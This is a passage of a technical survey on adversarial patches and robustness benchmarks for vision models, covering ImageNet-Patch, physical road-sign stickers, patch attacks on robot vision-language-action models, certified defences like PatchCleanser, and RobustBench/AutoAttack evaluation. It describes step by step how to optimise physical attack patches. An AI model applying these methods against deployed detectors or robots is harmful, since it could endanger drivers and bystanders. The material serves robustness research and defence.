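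There may be an indirect link between patches and L-infinity perturbations. If the weights of a linear score all have the same magnitude, how much an attacker can raise the score depends only on the total change to the image. An L-infinity attacker can make a total change of 4/255 × 150,528, or about 2,360. A patch that changes each of its 7,500 coordinates by 0.5 makes a total change of 3,750, so it would raise the score 1.6 times as much. If the weights differ, the attacker can raise the score further by placing the patch where they are largest.

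### Making one patch work in many scenes

A sticker on a road sign has to work from several distances and angles, in sun and in shade, and on signs that the attacker has never photographed. The attacker therefore computes it on many simulated scenes at once. Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-Patch*, write the problem as

minimise over z the average of L(x with A(z) pasted in, t) over images x and transformations A,

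where t is the label that the attacker wants and A is a random rotation, shift or change of scale. The loss here is the loss for the wrong label t, so the attacker lowers it instead of raising it. The procedure is:

1. Start with a patch of random colours.
2. Draw a random transformation, apply it to the patch and paste the result into each training image.
3. Compute the loss and its gradient with respect to the patch. Pasting only multiplies and adds, so the gradient passes through it.
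4. Change the patch a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and return to the second step.

A detail that helps at one angle but hurts at others tends to cancel out over many rounds, which favours patterns that work at most angles. An attacker who doesn't know the target model can also sum the losses of several other networks, hoping that a patch that misleads all of them will mislead the target too.

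According to Pintor and colleagues, the first physical attack on deep networks was in 2016, when Sharif and colleagues used printed eyeglass frames to evade a face-recognition system. Brown and colleagues introduced the universal patch in 2017. They optimised it over locations, scales, rotations and several networks, so that a single sticker could push many images towards a chosen label. In 2018 Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on road signs and caused a classifier to misclassify a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

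### ImageNet-Patch

Optimising a new patch for every model is slow, so Pintor and colleagues made ten patches once and released them as a benchmark. Each is a 50 by 50 pixel square that targets one label, such as "banana" or "electric guitar". They optimised each patch for 5,000 rounds on 20 images and three older networks (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet), rotating it by up to 22.5 degrees and shifting it by up to 68 pixels from the centre. They pasted every patch into the same 5,000 test images that RobustBench uses, at random angles and positions, producing 50,000 altered images.

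The table shows three standard networks and three adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks from RobustBench. None of the six was used to optimise the patch. The last column gives the share of images to which the network assigned the patch's target label.

| Network | Accuracy without patch | Accuracy with patch | Target label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.7% | 46.9% | 9.0% |
| MobileNet | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% |
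| Inception v3 | 69.6% | 41.2% | 10.6% |
| Robust, Engstrom et al. | 62.5% | 49.5% | 0.5% |
| Robust, Salman et al. | 64.1% | 48.6% | 0.3% |
| Robust, Wong et al. | 53.5% | 38.5% | 0.3% |

Accuracy fell by 13 to 16 percentage points in the robust networks and by 20 to 28 in the other group, though Pintor and colleagues call the losses similar. The robust networks started with lower accuracy, so the two groups averaged about the same on patched images, at 45.5% and 47.4%.

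The robust networks almost never returned the target label. Some of their errors may have little to do with the patch's design, because any opaque square near the centre can hide part of the object. Pintor and colleagues also tested random patches on 127 networks and found that accuracy under them closely tracked accuracy on unaltered images. Accuracy under the optimised patches tracked it less closely, and the adversarially trained networks did better than the trend predicted. Pintor and colleagues conclude that adversarial training helps against patches, but less clearly than against the perturbations it was designed for.

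The patches in ImageNet-Patch were made using networks other than those tested, so the results understate what an attacker with access to the tested model could do. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate patch for each of 500 ImageNet images. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels, about 0.5% of the image, reduced the accuracy of an undefended vision transformer to 14.6%. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2%, reduced it to zero. The ImageNet-Patch patches cover more than twice the area of these larger patches, yet standard networks withstood them on almost half of the images.

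### Patches on real road signs

Digital tests leave out much of what makes a physical attack hard. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark of 14,651 traffic signs in 8,433 street photographs from around the world. For each sign, it estimates how a flat sticker would look given the sign's angle and the light. The paper tests three object detectors, which have to find the sign as well as name it. The attacker knows the detector but computes only one patch for each type of sign, which is realistic for someone who wants to hand out stickers.

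Hingun and colleagues conclude that clearly visible patches succeed on fewer than 28% of signs against an undefended model and on about 1% against a defended one. Both figures are close to the results for the smallest patch, which is 10 by 10 inches, but do not hold for larger patches. The next table gives success rates on the version of the benchmark that sorts signs into 11 groups by shape and size. A patch succeeds if the detector recognises the sign without it but misses or misnames the sign with it. The last column gives results for the smallest patch on a single computer-drawn sign pasted into photographs, a common method in earlier work.

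| Detector | 10 × 10 in | 10 × 20 in | Two of 10 × 20 in | 10 × 10 in, drawn sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 39.2% | 56.1% | 82.0% | 73.1% |
| YOLOF | 38.9% | 52.8% | 86.1% | 88.6% |
| DINO | 28.0% | 38.4% | 83.5% | 56.9% |
| Faster R-CNN, adversarially trained | 5.1% | 23.5% | 53.6% | 43.9% |
| YOLOF, adversarially trained | 12.7% | 34.7% | 64.3% | 73.4% |
| DINO, adversarially trained | 0.1% | 0.1% | 4.3% | 22.6% |

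Sticker size affects the success rate most in this table. The two large stickers are about as big as those Eykholt and colleagues used, so the high success rates in that earlier work are consistent with these results. Hingun and colleagues reasonably argue that stickers this large would attract attention, but a car that misses a stop sign is in danger even if a pedestrian has noticed the sticker.

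Lighting had a larger effect than perspective. The patch threat model lets a pixel take any value from 0 to 1, but white ink in the shade may photograph as grey, so a physical attacker has a smaller range of pixel values than the mask formula suggests. The benchmark models this by replacing the patch P with αP + β, where α sets the contrast and β the brightness, both estimated from the sign itself. When Hingun and colleagues left out the lighting adjustment, success rates rose by 23 percentage points against YOLOF and by 14 against Faster R-CNN. The position of the patch on the sign also had a considerable effect on success rates.

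The benchmark is still a simulation, so the researchers checked it by photographing 44 signs with and without a printed patch. Their best lighting model predicted the patch's pixel values with a typical error of 0.11 on the 0-to-1 scale. That is seven times the L-infinity budget of 4/255, so a physical attacker could hardly rely on changes that small.

### Would stronger attacks do better?

Hingun and colleagues suspected that their attacks might be too weak, so they tried several others on the adversarially trained detectors. Using a separate patch for each individual sign raised the success rate of the smallest patches from 5.1% to 16.0% on Faster R-CNN, from 17.7% to 28.2% on YOLOF and from 0.1% to 2.7% on DINO. Their main results give 12.7% rather than 17.7% for the same attack on YOLOF. Patches made for another detector mostly did worse, and random colour changes during the optimisation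 made almost no difference.

Stronger attacks help, but most attempts on these detectors still failed. Hingun and colleagues describe the success rate of the separate patches as an upper bound for all their threat models, but it is only the best result their search achieved. In the main version of the benchmark, which has 100 sign types, the attacker had only five photographs of each type, and the researchers acknowledge that more photographs might help.

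One reason for caution is that the adversarially trained DINO missed 9.4% of signs when they had no patch but only 1.8% when they had the smallest one. Hingun and colleagues suspect that the detector overfitted to the patches it saw in training. It may have learned that a colourful square means a sign is present, and a different kind of patch might not provide that clue. They describe their conclusion that these detectors are robust as tentative.

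### Robots and driving systems

Several groups have recently attacked vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. A robot acts on a stream of images, so a patch that stays in view can interfere with every step of a task. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to compute patches that weaken the match between the model's internal representations of the image and the instruction. The method needs no knowledge of the model's architecture or the robot arm, and it substantially raised the failure rate on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks.

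Other papers vary the attacker's knowledge and goals. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) limits the patch's area and pastes it at a random position, skew and rotation at every time step, much as in the optimisation over transformations described above. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), the attacker tries to cause a particular movement whenever the patch is visible, and in the harder setting sees only the model's output actions. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) let the attacker see only the first moments of a task, and the patch then stays fixed for the rest of it. Their patches significantly reduced task success in simulation and on real robots.

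*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports a digital attack on 2,000 images from a standard set of German traffic signs, with patches covering 2.4% of each image. A wide convolutional network and a ResNet-50, both trained normally, still classified 76.1% and 76.6% of the patched signs correctly. These patches were much less effective than those Zhou and colleagues fitted to single ImageNet images, although the data, networks and attacks all differ.

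### Why a bounded region allows a proof

If a defender knows roughly how large the patch can be, covering it removes its influence completely, whatever is on it. But this is difficult because the defender doesn't know where the patch is.

The most influential defence is *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021). It starts from a set of square masks placed so that any patch of the assumed size fits entirely under at least one of them. Along each axis, masks of width w start every s pixels, the first at pixel 0. A patch of width p that extends past the right edge of the first mask starts at pixel w − p + 1 or later. The next mask, at pixel s, must start no later than that, so w must be at least p + s − 1. For 32-pixel-wide patches and six masks along each axis of a 224-pixel image, the masks start every 33 pixels and are 64 pixels wide, and there are 36 in all.

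The defended classifier then works as follows:

1. Classify the image 36 times, each time under a different mask. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. If they disagree, take each masked copy whose label differs from the most common one and add every possible second mask to it. If all these doubly masked copies give the same label as the singly masked one, return that label.
3. If no copy passes the second step, return the most common label from the first.

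To certify an image, the defender classifies the unaltered version, whose correct label is known, under every pair of masks. There are 666 pairs, including each mask paired with itself. If all 666 labels are correct, no patch of the assumed size, whatever its content and position, can make the defended classifier mislabel this image.

Once a mask covers the patch, the patched image and the original are identical, so the network's output is already known from the check. The proof uses this to rule out a wrong label at each of the three steps. In the first step, the mask that covers the patch gives the correct label, so the 36 labels cannot all agree on a wrong one. In the second step, one of the second masks covers the patch and gives the correct label, so the doubly masked versions cannot all agree on a wrong one either. If the most common label is wrong, the copy whose mask covers the patch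 is among those tested in the second step. All its doubly masked versions give the correct label, so the classifier returns that label before it reaches the third step.

The defender never searches over what the patch might contain. A few hundred classifications cover every possible content because the patch can be in so few places. The same masks would not help against altered pixels scattered over the whole image, since masking them all would cover the picture too.

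### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Earlier certified defences either used networks in which each internal feature depends on only a small part of the image, or classified many partial views and took a vote. A patch then affects only a limited number of features or votes, so it cannot change the result if the leading class is far enough ahead. But small views contain little information, and the best of these defences classified only about 55% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly. PatchCleanser works with any classifier, and *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) notes that masking has since outperformed voting.

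The table shows results for one square patch covering about 2% of an ImageNet image. PatchGuard is one of the earlier defences. PatchCURE is a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser, and VOT-CrossCert is a recent voting defence. Zhou and colleagues measured both to compare them with their own defence, MRCert.

| Defence | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% |
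| PatchCleanser | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCleanser, trained on worst-case masks | 82.0% | 63.1% |
| PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| VOT-CrossCert | 71.4% | 41.2% |
| MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% |

The third row comes from *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023). An image passes the check only if the network recognises it with two pieces masked, so Saha, Yu and colleagues trained the network on the pairs of masks that raised its loss most. The gain was larger for patches covering 3% of the image, where certified accuracy rose from 58.1% to 62.3%.

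PatchCleanser can fail almost entirely without suitable training. On the German traffic signs, the original version certified 1.7% of images for the wide convolutional network and 4.8% for the ResNet-50, because the networks misread signs with parts hidden. It also slightly lowered accuracy under actual patches. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* reports that *mask-aware* training raised the certified share to 53.5% and 60.0%, and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points. Each setting was trained only once.

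All these figures assume one square patch of known maximum size. Certified accuracy fell to 46.1% when Xiang and colleagues allowed a patch of 64 by 64 pixels, about 8% of the image, and to 20.5% when the patch could cover a quarter of the image. In further tests on 500 images, certified accuracy was 68.2% for a square covering 1% of the image but 49.8% for any rectangle of that area, because long thin patches need their own masks. It was 45.8% for two squares of 1% each, compared with 63.2% for a single square of 2%. With two patches, the defender has to mask two places at once, and an image passes the check only if it is still classified correctly with four masks applied instead of two.

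*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure, 75.5% certified accuracy for 2% patches. The defence applies a single round of masks, at least six of which cover any patch. If the masked copies disagree and one label appears exactly six times, the defence returns that label. The paper proves that the masks cover the patch, but not that the vote returns the correct label. An attacker can influence every copy in which the patch is still visible. If exactly six of those gave the same wrong label and one more gave the correct label, the correct label would appear seven times and the rule would return the wrong one. Such an attack may be very hard to carry out, but a certificate has to rule it out, so 75.5% is not yet comparable with the figures in the table.

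### Detection, and images that already carry a patch

Some defences guarantee only that an attack will raise an alarm, which is easier to guarantee than a correct classification. Xiang and colleagues measured 74.3% certified accuracy for one such defence, Minority Reports, against patches covering 2% of the image. In *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025), certified accuracy was 0.5 to 5.8 percentage points below accuracy on unaltered images, on ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and traffic signs. However, an attacker can set off the alarm at will. That may be acceptable if a person can take over, but a fully autonomous car would have no such person.

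PatchCleanser's check also needs an unaltered image with a known label. It therefore measures how often the system would withstand an attack, but it cannot certify an image received in use, which may already carry a patch. The check could instead use the network's own output as the label and certify an image if every pair of masks leaves that output unchanged. Zhou and colleagues prove that a patched image that has fooled the network never passes this modified check if the original image passed the first one, because one of the masks covers the patch and restores the correct label, which differs from the network's output for the whole image.

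MRCert avoids this by using up to four masks and applying different conditions to images that seem clean and to those that seem patched. Among the patched ImageNet images that had fooled the undefended network, it returned the correct label with a valid certificate for 35.1% when the patch was 16 pixels wide and for 24.8% when it was 32 pixels wide. PatchCURE certified none of them. The stricter conditions explain why MRCert's certified accuracy on unaltered images is well below PatchCURE's in the table.

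## How do robustness benchmarks run a norm-bounded test?

A benchmark has to fix the threat model and the attack in advance so that different models' scores are comparable. RobustBench is the most widely used benchmark for adversarial robustness, according to *VanillaBench* (2026). Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) created it because many published defences were less robust than their papers claimed. It runs the same four attacks, together called AutoAttack, on every image classifier and ranks the classifiers by their robust accuracy under one norm at one budget.

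### What RobustBench ranks and what it excludes

The L-infinity leaderboards use a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and an L2 leaderboard uses 0.5 for CIFAR-10. Croce and colleagues took these budgets from earlier papers, where they were chosen so that perturbations within them should not change the correct label. Separate leaderboards rank models on common corruptions such as fog and blur, with no attacker, by averaging scores over corruption types and severities. In 2020 Croce and colleagues suggested adding leaderboards for sparse perturbations and patches, but neither has one.

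Croce and colleagues report accuracy under attack but not certified accuracy, which is often far below the true robust accuracy, especially for networks not trained for certification. One network on the CIFAR-10 list was trained for it. AutoAttack lowers this network's accuracy to 32.64%, and the network's developers proved that its robust accuracy is at least 32.24%, so the true value is known to within half a point. But the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

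RobustBench accepts a model only if it meets three conditions:

- Its gradients with respect to the input are not zero in general. A model that rounds its inputs to a few levels, for example, gives a gradient-based attack nothing to follow.
- It has no random component. Random components make the gradients noisy, and the label of the same image can change from one run to the next, so robust accuracy would need a different definition.
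- It does not solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies an image. Computing gradients through such a loop is very expensive or impossible.

Models that break these rules often make the standard attacks fail without becoming much more robust. Testing them properly requires an adaptive attack designed for the particular defence, and no standard procedure does this reliably. Croce and colleagues concede that the rules may bias the leaderboard and plan to relax them if a reliable standard test appears.

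### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed AutoAttack to work without tuning. They blamed many inflated scores on PGD's fixed step size, its usual loss, and testing with PGD alone.

AutoAttack begins with APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, using the cross-entropy loss. The first step has length 2ε, twice the budget, so the search can cross the allowed set quickly. In a run of 100 steps, APGD checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since that check. After halving, it restarts from the best point so far.

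The next attack is APGD with a different loss, because the cross-entropy can lose its gradient. Write z for the scores that the network gives to the labels and p for the resulting probabilities. The gradient of the cross-entropy is

∇L = (p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ, summed over the wrong labels i.

Suppose the scores are 5 for the correct label and 3 and 1 for two others. The correct label then has a probability of 0.87, and the gradient is usable. If the network multiplies all its scores by 100, it still returns the same label for every image, but the wrong labels now have probabilities of about 10⁻⁸⁷ or less. In ordinary single-precision arithmetic these round to zero, p_y rounds to 1, and the whole gradient vanishes. Croce and Hein therefore introduced the difference of logits ratio (DLR),

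DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

In the example, the DLR loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5 both before and after the multiplication. Across 43 models, accuracy under APGD averaged 54.0% with the cross-entropy loss and 48.5% with the DLR loss. AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which pushes each image towards nine wrong labels in turn, enough to cover every wrong label on CIFAR-10. Targeting made the attack stronger on 35 of 36 CIFAR and ImageNet models, and in one case accuracy fell from 48.4% to 35.9%.

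The third attack, FAB, is a minimum-norm attack that also targets nine wrong labels in turn. Because it searches differently, it often succeeds on images where APGD fails.

Square Attack comes last and uses no gradients. For up to 5,000 queries, it changes randomly placed square blocks of the image and keeps each change that moves the network's scores closer to a misclassification. The squares can cover the whole image and every change stays within the norm budget, so despite its name it is not a patch attack.

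Each attack runs only on the images that the previous ones failed to break. Croce and colleagues give an example in the software's documentation that uses 50 CIFAR-10 images and only the two APGD attacks. The model classified 46 images correctly. APGD with the cross-entropy loss broke 19 of them, and APGD with the DLR loss broke one of the remaining 27. This left a robust accuracy of 52%, compared with 58% under plain PGD.

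The table shows the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 defences against each attack run alone, at budgets of 8/255 or just below. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Defence | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.8% | 59.1% | 33.6% | 31.2% | 64.2% | 29.4% |
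| Neural level sets | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

The choice of gradient-based attack hardly matters for ordinary adversarial training. Against the level-set network, the cross-entropy loss is almost useless, but dividing the scores by a constant made it work much better. On this defence and some others, one attack fails badly but another succeeds. The DLR attack was the most reliable of the four and was never more than 12 points behind the best of them, while APGD with the cross-entropy loss was once 89 points behind.

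Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported. The gap was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim that it finds every error.

### Current scores

As of April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench had 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images. It is a very large convolutional network, WideResNet-94-16, trained with 300 million synthetic images. PGD adversarial training from 2018 scores 44.04% on the same test. The best L2 score on CIFAR-10 is 84.97%. The top ImageNet model at 4/255 is a Swin-L transformer, with 59.68% robust accuracy and 78.62% accuracy on unaltered images. CIFAR-100 is much harder than CIFAR-10, with a best score of 42.66%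 at 8/255.

Better models may now exist. The newest entries on the CIFAR-10 list date from 2024, and as of August 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed the last change to the code as March 2025.

The leaderboard probably understates how much accuracy on unaltered images networks lose when they are made robust. An ordinarily trained network on the CIFAR-10 list has 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% under attack. Its accuracy on unaltered images is only 1.1 points higher than the leader's, but it is a far smaller network. *VanillaBench* criticises RobustBench for not providing undefended baselines and adds reference models. It finds that recent models have narrowed the gap in ordinary accuracy, but the gap remains substantial, especially on CIFAR-100.

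### Gradient masking on the leaderboard

The level-set network has a mild form of gradient masking, since changing the loss restores a useful gradient. In k-Winners-Take-All, the problem is built into the network, because each layer keeps only its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which outputs are kept, so the loss changes abruptly and the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the loss nearby.

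The paper that introduced this defence reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack lowered to 18.50%. The gradient-based attacks caused most of the drop, and Square Attack then lowered the score by more than 10 further points. As with the sparse attacks, the fact that random search found perturbations the gradient-based attacks missed suggests that the gradients are misleading. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, the score fell to 7.40%. The single run had missed perturbations that were within the original budget.

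Because of this case, AutoAttack now warns users when Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. The warning doesn't catch every problem. MeanSparse adds an operator to an adversarially trained network. When an internal feature is close to its average, the operator replaces it with the average. Within that range the operator's output is constant, so its gradient is zero. AutoAttack gave the modified CIFAR-10 network a score of 75.28%, which would have put it in first place. Later tests computed the network's output with the real operator but the gradient with a smooth substitute, and APGD then lowered the score to 73.10%.

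RobustBench does not mark the MeanSparse result as potentially unreliable, so Square Attack evidently found too little to trigger the warning. Square Attack is usually much weaker than APGD when gradients are intact, and in the table above it was nine points behind on ordinary adversarial training. Masking can therefore weaken the gradient-based attacks somewhat without making Square Attack stronger than they are.

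MeanSparse and one other defence on the leaderboard each modify a network that has its own entry, so one can check whether the addition helped. The other defence adds a block based on differential equations, and its score fell when testers tried perturbations computed against the original network.

| Addition | Data set | AutoAttack | Best known attack | Original network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on WideResNet-94-16 | CIFAR-10 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
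| MeanSparse, on RaWideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| MeanSparse, on WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% |
| Differential-equation block, on WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |

In every row, the network with the addition seemed more robust than the original under AutoAttack but was less robust under a better attack. The apparent gains arose because AutoAttack had missed adversarial perturbations that existed.

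Such large corrections are rare. Of the 99 entries on the CIFAR-10 L-infinity list, only four have a best-known score more than half a point below their AutoAttack score: the three in the table and k-Winners-Take-All. This is encouraging, but the number partly depends on how many people have tried to design a better attack for each model.

### Unreliable attack code

Researchers who test their own defences often take an attack from a software library, and the library's version may be much weaker than the original. RobustBench avoids this source of error by running the same code on every model, independently of the people who submitted the model.

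Cinà and colleagues measured this in *AttackBench*. They ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks, from six libraries and from the original code, against CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. Each implementation had 2,000 queries per image, counting every forward and every backward pass. For each image, they took the smallest perturbation that any attack had found as the best known solution. They then scored each attack by its optimality,

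(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*),

where ρ is the accuracy on unaltered images, ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the best known solutions bring accuracy to zero, and A and A* are the areas under the robustness–perturbation curves of the attack and of the best known solutions. The area up to ε₀ equals the average size of the smallest perturbation found, with misclassified images counted as zero and larger sizes cut off at ε₀. Suppose a model classifies two images correctly and the best known perturbations have sizes 0.02 and 0.06. If an attack finds 0.03 and 0.06, then A is 0.045 and A* is 0.04, so the optimality is (0.06 − 0.045)/(0.06 − 0.04), or 75%.

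On CIFAR-10, L1-APGD had an optimality of 90.9% in its original version but only about 26% in the ART library. ART starts the attack five times at each perturbation budget instead of once, so it ran out of queries before trying small budgets. The low figure is therefore partly due to the query limit, and ART's version might do well with more queries. For L-infinity attacks on ImageNet, the original APGD code reached an optimality of 39.1%, and the AdvLib library's version reached 97%. The original used the cross-entropy loss by default, while AdvLib used the DLR loss.

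Some of the programs had errors. One attack in Foolbox crashed when it projected L0 perturbations, and a TorchAttacks version of another attack failed on images with a particular label. Running an attack with an unlimited budget can expose many such faults, because the attack could then replace the picture entirely and should succeed on every image. Foolbox's version of the Brendel & Bethge attack succeeded on only 38% of CIFAR-10 images in the L1 test.

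No attack reached 100% optimality across the models, which supports using ensembles of attacks. Almost all the best attacks normalise the gradient, so that its length does not determine the step size. The top-ranked attacks all reduce their step size as they run.

In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) report no new measurements but make three general complaints based on the same experiments. Papers test attacks on different models with different measures of success, libraries rewrite attacks without checking them against the original code, and comparisons don't account for how much computation each attack uses. They warn that a model that scores well against a weak attack may still be easy to fool in practice, and note that the European AI Act now requires high-risk systems to be robust.

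### Rankings at one budget and at all budgets

Each RobustBench score is a single point on a model's robustness–perturbation curve. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis et al., July 2026) measured whole curves for 30 defences, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, under the L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity norms. It used 1,000 images for each model.

The researchers built a separate ensemble of minimum-norm attacks for each norm. The procedure starts with no attacks and repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack improves the average optimality most per extra query, until it reaches a limit of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. The L0 ensemble consists mainly of σ-zero, while the others rely heavily on a minimum-norm version of APGD they developed. They chose the ensembles on 17 of the models and tested them on the other 13, where the average optimality was almost the same.

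Scionis and colleagues compared these ensembles with AutoAttack by running AutoAttack at ten budgets for each model and joining the results into a curve. Over the whole curve, the 12,000-query ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 new models under L1, 12 under L2 and 10 under L-infinity.

At the standard L-infinity budgets, AutoAttack was slightly better on average, and the two methods never differed by more than 0.9 points on any of the 30 models. This close agreement between two rather different searches suggests that a standard L-infinity score for an ordinary adversarially trained model is about right. The methods agree less closely under norms that a model was not trained against. One ImageNet model trained against L-infinity attacks kept 20.3% accuracy under AutoAttack's L2 version at a budget of 3, but 15.5% under the new ensemble. By contrast, on the four CIFAR-10 models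 trained only against L2 attacks, the two methods agreed to within 0.1 points at the usual L2 budget.

Rankings depend heavily on the choice of budget. Under L2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved at least five places as the budget changed. One of them, trained against L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks together, scored 12 points below an L-infinity-trained model at the usual budget of 0.5 but above it at larger budgets. Under L-infinity on ImageNet, all 10 models moved at least two places.

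Scionis and colleagues observed only one pair of models whose L-infinity curves crossed beyond the standard budget. Most of the L-infinity rank changes must therefore occur below that budget, where accuracy on unaltered images still strongly affects the ranking. A model that leads at 8/255 or 4/255 will usually still lead against somewhat larger L-infinity perturbations.

To rank models without choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index. It divides the average size of the smallest perturbations found for a model by the same average for an imaginary model that is as robust on each image as the best real one. The top CIFAR-10 model under L-infinity scores 87.7%. Averaging over all budgets is still a choice, however, because it gives large budgets, where the picture may have changed visibly, as much weight as small ones. The researchers advise users to look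 at the part of the curve that matters for their application.

A more serious limitation is that the ensembles contain only gradient-based white-box attacks. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot properly test defences that mask gradients. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, was the most effective of AutoAttack's four attacks against k-Winners-Take-All, and the new ensembles have no equivalent. The index also depends on which models are compared, so adding a strong defence can lower the other models' scores.

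### Rankings across norms

Scionis and colleagues also argue that available benchmarks do not cover robustness to sparse perturbations. This is true of RobustBench, but MultiRobustBench, a separate leaderboard, combines several types of attack. Their results show how much a model's rank can depend on the norm. The next table gives the Defense Optimality Index ranks of six of the 20 CIFAR-10 models.

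| Trained against | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, the L-infinity leader | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| L-infinity, ResNet-18 | 19 | 16 | 13 | 9 |
| L2, ResNet-18 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| L1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| L1, L2 and L-infinity | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| L0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

The L-infinity leader kept 66.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, but at most 7.8% at the usual L1 budget of 12. The two ResNet-18 models come from the same paper, and the one trained against L2 attacks does better than the other under every norm except L-infinity. Training against L0 attacks gave the best L0 result but almost no protection under the other norms.

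Across all 20 CIFAR-10 models, the rank correlation between the L-infinity and L1 scores is about zero. Much of this is due to the mixture of training methods, but the correlation is still just 0.3 among the 12 models trained only against L-infinity attacks. The L-infinity ranking was a fair guide to the L1 ranking only on ImageNet, where all 10 models were trained against L-infinity attacks and the correlation is about 0.85. Three of the ImageNet models, all from one research group, are near the top under every norm.

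Even on ImageNet, models with similar L-infinity scores can differ widely in L1 robustness. Two of the models kept 45.2% and 46.0% accuracy in the standard test, which uses AutoAttack at an L-infinity budget of 4/255. At an L1 budget of 40, their accuracies were 8.6% and 36.0%.

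## Do models that pass an L-infinity test fail against other shapes?

Models that pass an L-infinity test usually do fail against other shapes, but how badly depends on the shape. L-infinity tests have no pass mark, so "passing" here means reaching a robust accuracy typical of adversarial training. Networks that pass keep most of that accuracy under L2 attacks of the usual size, but very little under attacks that change a few coordinates a lot. Even against the latter, they often do slightly better than undefended networks. Robustness transfers partially to another shape if an L-infinity-trained network resists that shape better than an undefended network does, but worse than a network trained against it.

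### The same network under three norms

Croce and Hein (2022) ran the best-controlled comparison in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models*. They trained a separate WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 against each norm, then attacked every network with the two APGD attacks from AutoAttack. The last column gives the union, the share of images that a network classifies correctly under attack in all three norms.

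| Trained against | No attack | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 82.6% | 52.0% | 59.7% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| L2 | 88.2% | 35.9% | 70.9% | 36.1% | 31.3% |
| L1 | 83.7% | 30.7% | 65.1% | 61.6% | 30.7% |

An undefended ResNet-18 in the same paper had 0.0% accuracy under each norm, so L-infinity training gives some protection against L1 attacks. But the L-infinity-trained network is only 15% as accurate as the L1-trained one under L1 attacks, compared with 84% as accurate as the L2-trained one under L2 attacks.

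L1 training transfers to L-infinity much better than L-infinity training transfers to L1. The L-infinity test is the harder of the two, since the network trained for it gets only 52.0% at a budget of 8/255, while the L1-trained network gets 61.6% at an L1 budget of 12. An easier L-infinity test therefore can't explain the difference. Of the three networks, the one with the best L-infinity score has by far the lowest accuracy in the last column.

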